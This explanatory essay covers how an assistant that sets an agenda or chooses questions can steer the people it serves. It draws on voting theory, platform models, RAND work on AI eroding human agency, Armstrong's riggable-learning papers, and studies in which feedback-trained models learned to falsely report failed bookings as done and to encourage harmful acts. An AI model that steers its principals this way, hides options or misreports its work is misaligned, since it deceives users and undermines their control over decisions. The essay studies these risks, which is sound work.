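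Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described an employer who cares more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than three points, the employer picks the brighter one. Otherwise the employer picks the more experienced one. The rule seems sensible, but it leads to a circle with applicants like these:

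| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z because of the candidates' experience, but prefers Z to X because Z scored six points higher. An assistant could get Z the job by asking the employer to choose first between X and Y, and then between X and Z.

Tversky tested this with five gambles, which ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4. He screened 18 students and kept the eight whose early answers suggested that they might choose in circles. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, and six of the eight chose in circles. One student took the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but in only 15% of choices between the two at the ends. In a similar experiment with college applicants,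 none realised that their choices were circular, and a few firmly denied it and asked to see the record.

Researchers still disagree about whether individuals have circular preferences. *Transitivity of preferences* reconsiders Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and concludes that unambiguous evidence is lacking. A person whose ranking changes between occasions can produce circular choice percentages without ever holding a circular preference. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed sets of lotteries to encourage cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objected that their tests cannot properly distinguish circular preferences from a mixture of ordinary ones.

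An assistant could exploit either kind of person. Suppose a manager holds each of the three rankings of suppliers a third of the time, and her ranking may change between one question and the next. If the assistant asks her to choose between Ash and Birch, and then between the winner and Cedar, Cedar will win 56% of the time and the other two 22% each. The suppliers have equal chances only if her ranking stays the same for both questions.

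### How far a series of votes can go

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that majority cycles usually include almost every option. Suppose a group decides by majority on something that can vary in several ways, such as a budget with several lines. A series of votes can lead from almost any proposal to almost any other, with a majority preferring each new proposal to the one before. The series can even end at a proposal that everyone likes less than the one they started with. The theorem requires only that each person values similar proposals similarly and that no two people have matching preferences, even within a small range of proposals.

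For example, three partners have $90,000 to share as a bonus, and each cares only about their own part. An assistant puts three new proposals to them, one at a time:

| Proposal (in thousands) | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | $30 | $30 | – |
| First vote | $40 | $40 | $0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second vote | $0 | $45 | $10 | 2 and 3 |
| Third vote | $10 | $0 | $20 | 1 and 3 |

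Every proposal passes, yet all three partners end up with less than they had at the start.

Results like this made some political scientists very pessimistic about majority rule. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) replied in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that an agenda setter needs several advantages to have so much power. The setter has to know everyone's preferences, and people have to vote for even the slightest improvement without thinking about later votes. Moving a group from a central position to an extreme one may also take too many votes to be practical.

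The outcome also depends on the rules of procedure. British and American parliamentary rules normally put the existing arrangement to the vote last, so the final result must at least beat it. Under those rules, the partners would all have voted to go back to $30,000 each. People can also vote strategically if they see the whole agenda in advance and know one another's preferences. Partner 1 might then refuse the first offer of $40,000 because it leads to $10,000.

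An assistant's questions often lack both protections. The assistant usually asks one question at a time and reveals the next only after the principal answers. Feld and colleagues call this a forward moving agenda, and note that voters then can do little but state their preference at each step. This arrangement favours the agenda-setter most.

### The flying club

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried out agenda control on their large flying club. The club was going to meet once to decide by majority vote which aircraft it should have. Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members had strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. Levine and Plott had an opportunity to shape the agenda, so they designed a series of votes to lead to the kind of fleet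 they wanted, and the club chose it.

They then tested agendas on groups in a laboratory and concluded that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision. They did not yet know how wide that range was or exactly which principles the influence depended on.

An agenda can change the result even when there is no cycle. Bredereck and colleagues give an example that works equally well with aircraft. A club has three groups of members, all the same size:

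| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Mixed fleet | Small planes | Large planes |
| Group 2 | Small planes | Mixed fleet | Large planes |
| Group 3 | Large planes | Mixed fleet | Small planes |

In a direct vote, the mixed fleet would beat either alternative by two to one. But suppose the chair first asks, "Do you want the mixed fleet, or something else?" Groups 2 and 3 both vote for something else, each hoping to get its favourite. Small planes then beat large ones by two to one, so the club gets small planes even though two thirds of its members preferred the mixed fleet.

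In many European parliaments, including those of France, Germany and Spain, members accept or reject one option at a time until one passes. An option that would beat each of the others head-to-head is certain to win only if it comes last or second to last. An assistant helping a team choose a venue could likewise keep the team's favorite from winning by first proposing a venue that everyone finds acceptable but ranks second.

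### Take it or leave it

Someone who controls the agenda can settle the outcome with a single proposal if the alternative is bad. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants to spend as much as possible but needs voters to approve the budget. The voters can only accept or reject the official's proposal. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

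The same reasoning applies to one manager and one assistant. Suppose the manager would ideally spend €40,000 on a security audit, and dislikes spending too much exactly as much as spending too little. If she rejects the assistant's proposal, there will be no audit, which is €40,000 below her ideal. She will therefore accept any proposal up to €80,000, which is €40,000 above it. (At exactly €80,000 she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes.) A better fallback lowers the most she will accept:

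| What she gets if she says no | Highest proposal she will accept |
|---|---|
| €0 | €80,000 |
| €20,000 | €60,000 |
| €35,000 | €45,000 |
| €40,000 | €40,000 |

The fallback matters here even though the manager is completely rational. Defaults can also attract people for psychological reasons, but she accepts €80,000 only because the assistant has given her no better option.

Romer and Rosenthal used the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that if a new bridge is worth building, its best size does not depend on the condition of the old one. Romer and Rosenthal also predicted that Oregon school districts would spend more if they had a lower fallback budget, which is the amount the law allows when voters reject a proposal. The law calculated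 this amount partly from each district's spending in 1916, and in many districts it was zero. Voters might be better off if officials could raise some tax without asking them, because rejecting a proposal would then no longer leave schools without a budget.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law normally sets the fallback and the official cannot change it. An assistant may be able to change the fallback through timing. If it asks a manager about renewing a contract three months before expiry, she can say no and look elsewhere, but if it asks the day before, saying no may leave her with no supplier, so she will accept much worse terms.

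The assistant's power to make take-it-or-leave-it proposals also depends on nobody else being able to propose an alternative. If the manager can reply "Find me an audit for €40,000", the assistant loses most of its advantage. But to say that, she has to know what she wants and roughly what audits cost, and people often ask an assistant because they don't know these things.

### Steering with a series of questions

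*Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) studies assistants that question a person who does not know the options in advance. In its model, each question divides the available items into parts. "Casual or fine dining?", for example, divides restaurants into two. The user learns the average value of each part, picks the part with the highest average, and then answers a question that divides that part further, until one item is left.

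Each item has a value to the user and a payoff to the platform that runs the assistant. The platform knows its own payoffs but not the user's values, which the user does not know at the start either. The payoff might be advertising revenue, but Banchio and colleagues note that it could also represent safety or a balanced selection of news.

Suppose there are four items, worth 4, 0, 1 and 7 to the user. The assistant asks, "Do you want item 1, or something else?" The user compares 4 with the average of the other three, 2.67, so she takes item 1 and misses the item worth 7. If the assistant had asked about item 4 first, she would have compared 7 with an average of 1.67 and taken item 4. Both answers are correct given what she can see.

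This steering has a limit. When a question divides a set of items, at least one part has an average value at least as high as that of the whole set. The user always picks the part with the highest average, so the average value of the remaining items never falls from one question to the next. The item she ends up with is therefore worth at least the average of all the items, which is 3 here. No series of questions can lead her to the items worth 0 or 1, but the assistant can lead her to either of the others with a single question, by offering that item against all the rest.

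Banchio and colleagues also prove that the user never regrets an earlier answer. After each question, the remaining items include a part at least as good, on average, as any part she turned down. A user who took item 1 turned down a part that averaged only 2.67, so she has no reason to regret that choice, even though the part contained the item worth 7. Kanwal and Tran's test of looking back would not detect this, because she never learned what she had missed.

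### Why a platform would vary its questions

The model also shows why a platform does badly if it always asks its questions in the same order. Suppose it earns 100, 90, 80 and 1 from the four items and always recommends item 1 first. A user who values the items at 0, 1, 0 and 3 rejects item 1, and the remaining three are worth 1.33 to her on average. Item 2 is worth only 1 to her, so she would now reject it too. She will end up with item 4 whatever the platform asks next, and the platform will earn 1. If it had recommended item 2 first, the item's value to her would have equalled the average of 1. The model settles ties in the platform's favour, so she would have accepted item 2 and the platform would have earned 90.

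If the platform always starts with the same item, whichever item that is, it will be the wrong one for some user's values. If the platform instead picks one of its three profitable items at random, it starts with the right one a third of the time. Banchio and colleagues prove that, with n items, the best random policy earns on average at least 1/(n−1) of the highest payoff the platform could earn if it knew the user's values. This worst-case guarantee is a third of that payoff with four items, but only 1% with 101.

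The guarantee covers the platform's payoff, not the user's. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio suggests that this research bears on calls for full algorithmic transparency, because a fully predictable algorithm is also fragile. But the user in the last example did better when the platform was predictable. She got the item worth 3 to her, whereas a well-chosen first question would have given her the item worth 1. If the platform's aims conflict with the user's, this fragility may protect the user.

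These results depend on two strong assumptions about the user. One is that she is short-sighted, choosing the best part on offer without considering where later questions might lead. If the user who was offered an item worth 4 had thought ahead and said "something else", the remaining items would have been worth 0, 1 and 7, and every possible series of questions would have led her to the 7. A person who knows that more questions are coming may therefore be harder to steer than the user in the model.

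The other assumption is that the user can find out the average value of each part without any time or effort. In practice, she may have little idea what "something else" contains, and finding out takes time. She might settle for a mediocre first suggestion to avoid the effort, which would give the assistant more power than it has in the model.

### Options that never appear

So far, every item has stayed available, even if only under "something else". Banchio and colleagues also consider a platform that can hide items. If the user takes its recommendations at face value and has no alternative to the platform, it does best by showing her only the item it earns most from. The limit on steering then disappears. In the example with values of 4, 0, 1 and 7, the assistant could lead her to the item worth 0, which no series of questions could have done.

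If the user might leave and the platform does not know what it would take to keep her, the platform does best to give every item some chance of appearing instead of hiding some. The same is true if the user can see how good the hidden items are on average and can get them elsewhere. A traveller can check another website, but an employee who has to use the company's own assistant may not have that choice.

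Leaving out an option can also determine what a group chooses, and it takes less planning than arranging the order of votes. In the choice among suppliers, Ash wins if Cedar is left out, Birch wins if Ash is left out, and Cedar wins if Birch is left out. The department heads vote only once, and nothing in their votes shows that an option is missing.

### When AI sets the agenda for many decisions

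*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, studies what could happen if AI systems set the agenda throughout government and the economy. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. Its model is built around decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a decisive coalition.

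Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which people could lose collective agency, the ability to shape outcomes together:

- Human disenfranchisement: fewer people take part in decisions, for example because software replaces some of the committee.
- AI enfranchisement: AI systems gain decision-making power, for example by holding three of the five votes.
- AI agenda control: people keep all five votes, but an AI shapes which alternatives reach them.

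They propose tracking these changes by measuring the distribution, minimum size and membership of decisive coalitions. The process would end when a single coalition of the smallest possible size decided everything. They recommend that organisations monitor the trend, because individual changes may not look alarming, and that governments consider requiring human participation in high-stakes decisions.

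Agenda control is the hardest of the three to see in such figures. If an AI reduces a committee's options from 20 to three, any three of its five human members can still outvote the other two, so evaluators who count only votes would find no change. To detect the AI's influence, they would also have to examine how it chose the three options, or treat it as part of every group that can decide.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people do not know about the options an AI has excluded. He suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles. The override rate alone could be misleading, because neither the manager who accepts an €80,000 audit nor a user who gets exactly what she wanted has overridden anything.

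Boudreaux says he now sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. He can also then compare his list with the model's and notice if the model left out one of his options. The comparison would not reveal an option that neither he nor the model had mentioned.

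## Why an AI may gain from influencing the answers it asks for

A platform that earns more from some restaurants than others has an obvious reason to steer its users. An assistant with nothing to sell can also have a reason to steer them if its designers score it on how well it carries out instructions and it can influence which instructions people give.

### Easier instructions, higher scores

Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in *User maximization* (2016). Suppose designers build an AI to choose whichever policy gives it the best chance of carrying out the user's instructions. If the user has already given an instruction i, the AI chooses its policy p to maximise

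P(success | i, p),

and it can raise this only by doing the task better. But if the user has not yet decided, and the AI's behaviour affects the decision, the AI maximises

Σᵢ P(i | p) × P(success | i, p).

The first factor is the chance that the user gives instruction i. The AI now maximises a quantity that includes this chance, so it can also do better by getting the user to ask for something easier.

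Suppose an assistant succeeds 98% of the time when a manager tells it to renew a contract, and 60% of the time when she tells it to find a new supplier. If a neutral question leads half of managers to choose each option, the assistant succeeds 79% of the time. If it words the question so that 90% choose renewal, it succeeds 94% of the time, although it is no better at either task. Yudkowsky claims more broadly in *User manipulation* that, by default, an AI has a reason to influence people whenever reaching its goal involves them.

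The success rates that companies use to compare chatbots can have the same flaw. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that draft emails. Both succeed with 90% of routine emails, but the better model succeeds with 70% of difficult ones and the worse model with 30%. Everyone starts with a routine email, and those who get an excellent draft try a difficult one next. The better model writes more excellent drafts, so its users attempt more difficult emails and its overall success rate is lower, at 81.1% compared with 86.7% for the worse model.

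Li points out that a model could also raise its score by suggesting easy follow-up tasks, as chatbots do when they end an answer with an offer to do more. Li uses invented figures to show that this is possible and does not measure how often it happens.

### Cake or death

Stuart Armstrong, who devised the example of the valet, has studied AIs that learn their goals by asking people. In his "Cake or Death" thought experiment, named after an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch, an AI does not know whether it ought to produce cake or death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It scores one point per cake if cake is right, or one point per death if death is right. It asks a person which is right and treats the answer as final.

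Suppose the AI can ask a dull question, which gets the answer "cake" 90% of the time, or a seductive one, which gets "death" 90% of the time:

| Question | Points if "cake" | Points if "death" | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Seductive | 1 (10% chance) | 3 (90% chance) | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 |

The AI therefore asks the seductive question. Death scores more points only because the AI can produce more deaths than cakes. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would ask the dull question. Designers could rescale the points so that the AI's maximum score is 1 under either goal, but they would have to know in advance how much it could achieve.

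*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists other ways an AI could get the answer it prefers. It could choose whom to ask, or wait until the person is tired. It could use a word that the person understands differently, or pick hypothetical cases that lead people towards the general rule it wants. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answer.

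The AI might also decide not to ask. In Armstrong's post *Cake, or death!*, the AI initially considers cake and death equally likely to be right. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points. If it asks without having predicted the answer, it can expect (1 + 3)/2 = 2 points, so it asks. But if it predicts that the programmer will say "cake", asking is worth only 1 point, and it does better by staying uncertain and causing three deaths.

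This happens because the AI's view of what is right changes when it hears the answer, but not when it predicts the answer. To prevent this, Armstrong requires that the AI cannot expect any action, including asking, to shift its view in a particular direction. An AI that is unsure whether it will hear "cake" or "death" can still expect to learn from the answer, and its view may change a lot, but the possible changes have to balance out.

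### Learning that the AI cannot steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this requirement into a general definition. A reward function R gives a score to everything that might happen, and a learning process ρ says how likely each reward function is to be the right one, given what the AI has done and observed. The process is unriggable if, whatever has happened so far (hₘ), the quantity

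Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) × Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) R

is the same for every policy π. The first sum runs over the complete histories hₙ that could follow, the second runs over reward functions, and ξ stands for the AI's initial beliefs about its environment. In other words, no plan changes the reward function that the AI will learn on average. If some plan does change it, the process is riggable.

A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. This means that there is a fixed rule η, linking each possible environment μ to reward functions, such that for every complete history

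P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | hₙ, ξ),

where the sum runs over environments. Facts about the environment then settle which reward function is right, and the AI can only find out what those facts are.

The paper's example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. Banking is worth 10 points to a child who should be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 point to a child who should be a doctor. The same way of learning can fall into any of the three categories, depending on what the child believes beforehand:

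| What the child believes | Effect of choosing a parent | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | None on average, but it decides the career if they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | It decides the career | Riggable |

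Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable because, whatever an AI plans to do, its future beliefs about fixed facts must average out to its current ones. An unriggable process may still be influenceable, but Armstrong and his co-authors can always construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, though they may have to add possible environments or use odd reward functions. In the second row of the table, for example, if both parents would say banker, the constructed reward is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

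An AI may still be able to manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a switch that changes its goal to making the other side win. Whether or not it presses the switch, there is a 50% chance that its goal will be a win for white and a 50% chance that it will be a win for black, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will press the switch, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

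Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents to play the child on a small grid, where each step lost the agent 0.1 points. When the mother was certain to say banker and the father doctor, the agent learned to walk to the mother, hear "banker" and then collect the money, for 9.5 points. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9, but the agent's reward function became the banker's only after it heard the answer. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the agent learned to take the money without asking. It credited itself with 4.9 points, though by the doctor's reward function it had earned −0.1.

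The researchers propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. An AI that has to follow whatever instructions are in an envelope an hour from now could write them itself. If it instead has to follow the instructions a person would have put there had the AI never been turned on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. For an AI that asks questions, the designers could specify a standard question and have the AI act on how the person would have answered it. The designers would then have to choose that question, and the AI would have to estimate the answer. The researchers also accept that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

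A learning process can be uninfluenceable and still learn the wrong thing. An AI that found out what people wanted and then did the opposite could meet the definition. A reader commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's introduction to the paper, imagines an AI whose fixed goal is to make its teacher smile. The AI cannot influence its goal, because the goal never changes, but it has a strong reason to drug the teacher.

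### Questions chosen for their information

An AI could instead choose its questions by how much it expects to learn from them. In an online exchange with Armstrong, a critic argued that an AI gains no information from a question whose answer it can already predict. Armstrong replied that this is the problem if designers program the AI to treat an answer as an endorsement of a plan. An AI that needs a yes before it can act has a reason to obtain one even if it can already predict the answer, as the agent that walked to the mother did.

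Measuring how much information a question yields may not reveal that it is slanted either. The dull question gets "cake" 90% of the time, and the seductive one gets "death" 90% of the time. If the AI takes every answer at face value, it expects to learn 0.47 bits from either question (a fair coin flip gives one bit), so it has no reason to prefer the dull one.

The critic replied that the AI should update its beliefs consistently, so that it never expects a series of questions to change its view on average. Armstrong answered that this was exactly his definition of "unriggable". The critic thought this would be technically straightforward to achieve, and was more worried about an AI that starts out confident and badly wrong about what people want.

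A version of the cake example shows how the critic's approach could work. Suppose that 90% of people really want cake and that everyone answers the dull question truthfully. When asked the seductive question, everyone who wants death says "death", and so do eight in nine of those who want cake. Both questions produce the same answers as before. But an AI that knows how the seductive question works will realise that a person who says "death" still has an eight in nine chance of wanting cake, so it will bake one. The seductive question now has an expected score of 0.9 points, the same as baking a cake without asking. The dull question has an expected score of 1.2, so the AI asks that one.

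This solution requires the AI to know how each wording affects people, and to care about what they wanted before it asked. If people form the preference while answering, there may be no earlier preference to discover, and the AI's designers will need another way to decide which answer counts.

### When the AI changes the person

In the examples so far, the AI tries to change the answer it hears, whether or not the person's wishes also change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when the person's wishes do change. They describe the person by a variable θ, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges the AI. An action a can change both the state of the world s and the person, and T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each outcome. The person judges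 each step with a reward function R_θ, which changes when θ does.

In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him one anyway, he rates it −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later one +100. An AI that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings will convert him if it expects more than two steps with him. Bob ends up satisfied, but at the start he wanted the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later came to believe in them.

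The designers therefore have to decide which version of Bob the AI should serve:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | The AI gains by converting him |
| Bob at the end | The AI gains by converting him even in a single step |
| Bob at the start | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one |
| Every possible Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as with no AI | The AI may have to do nothing |

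Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. They compare standard reinforcement learning from human feedback to the second row, because people rate a response after reading it, when it may already have changed how they judge it.

Making the AI look only one step ahead does not remove its incentive to influence answers. Clickbait, for example, can get the next click even if it reduces the user's trust later. A slanted question also needs only one step, because it influences the person before they answer.

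*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar concern about personalised assistants, which aim to satisfy the preferences they have inferred and don't allow for the user changing. The limits on influence that Kanwal and Tran proposed are one response, but they are theoretical, like the work of Carroll and colleagues.

### What training on feedback has produced

Language models have learned to manipulate simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, to earn thumbs-up ratings from other language models playing the users.

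In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant no longer learned to lie, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they were sure they wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is very close to what Yudkowsky predicted, because the question gets the user to drop a request that the assistant cannot fulfil.

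In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. The researchers had designed the setting so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings, and they call this design unrealistic.

In conversations resembling therapy, where only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use, it also learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. It scored about the same on standard tests for flattery and toxicity as it had before training. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also learned harmful behaviour when the researchers trained them on such feedback, although all of these models are small and old by current standards.

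One criticism is that the model did not have to work out who was susceptible, since the descriptions it read labelled those users as gullible. Micah Carroll called this a poor design choice. He reported that in follow-up experiments without the label, models could still identify these users and learned the harmful behaviour slightly faster. He expects that a model could also learn to ask a question that reveals whether someone is susceptible and then decide how to treat them, but said that this needed more experiments.

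Williams and colleagues did not study real users. They cited a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues that found similar effects on human evaluators in lower-stakes tasks, but Carroll later co-wrote a post that questioned whether that study's evidence was valid.

Evidence from real users suggests that models learn to attract positive feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart emojis, which users had given to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version trained with no weight on them. Its tone became more cheerful, but it scored lower on helpfulness and safety. The researchers also found that pushing this training too far could make a model repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", perhaps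 because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. Repeating farewells games the score, but it is a much milder form of influence than talking someone out of a trip.

Training can also raise a score without having the intended effect on users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot that its developers trained mainly to increase engagement. They guided the training with reward models, which predict what people will prefer. One reward model scored the twelfth version higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had trained the chatbot too hard on the reward model's predictions, and they now aim to keep that rate below 65%.

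Neither study tested whether training led real users to ask for easier things. Li recommends that companies report which kinds of request users make and the success rate for each kind. These reports would show a move towards easier requests, but the company would still have to find out whether the model had steered its users or they had learned what it does well.

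## How assistants choose clarifying questions and what the questions leave out

An assistant may ask a clarifying question to settle what a vague request means before carrying it out. Designers usually want the question that gives the assistant the most information for the least effort from the user. A standard method for calculating this covers only the meanings the assistant has already identified.

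### Scoring a question in bits

Suppose a manager tells an assistant to "tidy up the customer list". The assistant thinks of four things she might mean and considers them equally likely:

- remove duplicate entries
- remove customers who have not ordered for years
- correct the formatting of names and addresses
- sort the list by region.

It measures its uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities,

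H(B) = −Σ B(h) log₂ B(h),

where B(h) is the probability it gives to reading h. Entropy is zero when the assistant is certain, and 2 bits when it has four equally likely readings. The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(B) − Σ P(a | q) × H(B | a),

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. To find the new probabilities after an answer, the assistant uses Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each reading by the chance that someone who meant it would give that answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

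| Question | After "yes" | After "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I remove any entries?" | 2 readings, 1 bit | 2 readings, 1 bit | 2 − 1 = 1 bit |
| "Should I sort it by region?" | 1 reading, 0 bits | 3 readings, 1.58 bits | 2 − (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58) = 0.81 bits |

The assistant therefore asks whether to remove any entries. If the manager says yes, it asks whether to remove duplicates, which provides another bit of information. After two answers only one reading is left, so it stops asking and starts work. The self-interested platform in Banchio's model also used questions to divide up the options, but it chose them based on what it would earn rather than how much information it would gain.

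### The reading that is not on the list

Suppose the manager instead wants to remove customers who have asked the company not to contact them, a reading that is missing from the assistant's list. She truthfully answers yes to removing entries and no to removing duplicates. The assistant then concludes with 100% probability that she wants to delete everyone who has not ordered for years. Its entropy falls from 2 bits to zero, just as it would if the conclusion were correct. Further questions cannot correct the mistake, because the missing reading has a probability of zero, and updating by Bayes' rule leaves it at zero.

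An assistant may fail to check whether its list is right even with the obvious fix of adding "something else" to it. Suppose the assistant gives "something else" a probability of 10% and assumes that a person who wants it is equally likely to answer yes or no to any question about the other four options. After the same two answers, the assistant is 90% sure that the manager wants to delete inactive customers. The probability of "something else" is still 10%, because neither question tested it. "Do you mean one of these four things?" would test it, but at the start that question is expected to provide only 0.47 bits of information, compared with 0.9 for asking about removing entries. An assistant that picks the highest-scoring question will therefore narrow down its list before checking whether the list is right, and it will never check if it stops once it is 80% sure.

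Information gain also does not account for how much harm a mistake would do. Confusing "sort by region" with "correct the formatting" wastes a few minutes, while confusing two kinds of deletion could lose records for good, but resolving either confusion yields one bit. Some designers instead use the value of information, which measures how much an answer would improve what the assistant does next. This helps account for how serious mistakes are, though the assistant can still weigh only the readings it has listed.

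### CA-BED

*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz et al., 2026) turned this procedure into a working system. At each step, a language model writes three candidate questions and estimates the probability of each answer under each hypothesis. The system simulates the conversation two steps ahead. It scores a question by averaging over the possible answers, assuming that it will follow each answer with the best question it has found. It stops when one hypothesis passes 80% probability or when it runs out of questions.

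Arnould and colleagues tested CA-BED on 20 Questions, with 111 possible items, and on 100 murder mysteries with five suspects each. They compared it with simply prompting the model to ask questions and with Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier method that eliminates a hypothesis as soon as one answer contradicts it.

| Method | 20 Questions solved | Murders solved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 57.7% | 27.6% |
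| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 60.4% | 29.0% |
| CA-BED, yes-or-no questions | 82.9% | 46.0% |
| CA-BED, multiple-choice questions | 89.2% | 38.0% |

Much of the improvement seems to come from treating answers as fallible. In CA-BED, an answer that contradicts a hypothesis reduces its weight to 30% instead of zero. When Arnould and colleagues made the same change to Uncertainty of Thoughts, it solved 90.1% of the 20 Questions games but only 33.0% of the murder mysteries. Multiple-choice questions shortened the average game of 20 Questions from 12.8 turns to 8.8. They appeared to do worse in the murder mysteries, where the model had trouble writing mutually exclusive answers, but with only 100 cases, that drop could be due to chance.

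Softer updates would also help the manager. After her two answers, the assistant would be only 53% sure that she wanted to delete inactive customers, so it would ask her directly. She would say no, and all four readings would be back at 25%. A designer could treat this as a sign that the right reading is missing, but under CA-BED's stopping rule the assistant would continue with the same list.

These games cannot show how often that happens in practice, because the right answer was always on the list. In addition, the same language model both asked and answered the questions. Arnould and colleagues say a model could write the list at the start and revise it later, but they did not test this.

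The researchers also gave the murder transcripts to a stronger reasoning model, which named the culprit in 94.9% of the transcripts produced with plain prompting but only 43.0% of those produced with CA-BED. They suggest that a model without a plan often checks a specific guess outright, while CA-BED asks about attributes and leaves the conclusion implicit. A colleague reviewing a CA-BED conversation might struggle to see why the assistant was so sure.

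Information gain can also be used to choose which products a survey shows next. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) does this after multiplying the gain by the chance that people will answer at all. The paper assumes that preferences stay fixed and that people choose product i from a menu with probability θᵢ / Σθⱼ, where θᵢ is the product's overall popularity and the sum covers the products shown. Under this formula, people who choose tea twice as often as coffee will do so whatever else is on the menu. The formula therefore allows no effect from decoys or middle options, and if they do have one, the system will mistake it for popularity. The paper tests the method in simulations, not on people.

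### Questions without a fixed list

An open question, such as "What would you like me to change?", would let the manager mention the customers who do not want to hear from the company. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model write questions as it went along, which they called generative active task elicitation. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they liked to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented examples for people to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead.

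GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases. In six of ten comparisons, it predicted better after asking questions than after reading a paragraph the person had written, and people found answering the questions no harder than writing. The paragraphs were sometimes wrong. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

Open questions still direct attention. GPT-4 asked one participant about the role of "societal systems and structures" when someone might feel compelled to steal bread. The participant could write anything, but the question already suggests that society is partly to blame. Survey designers try to avoid such wording.

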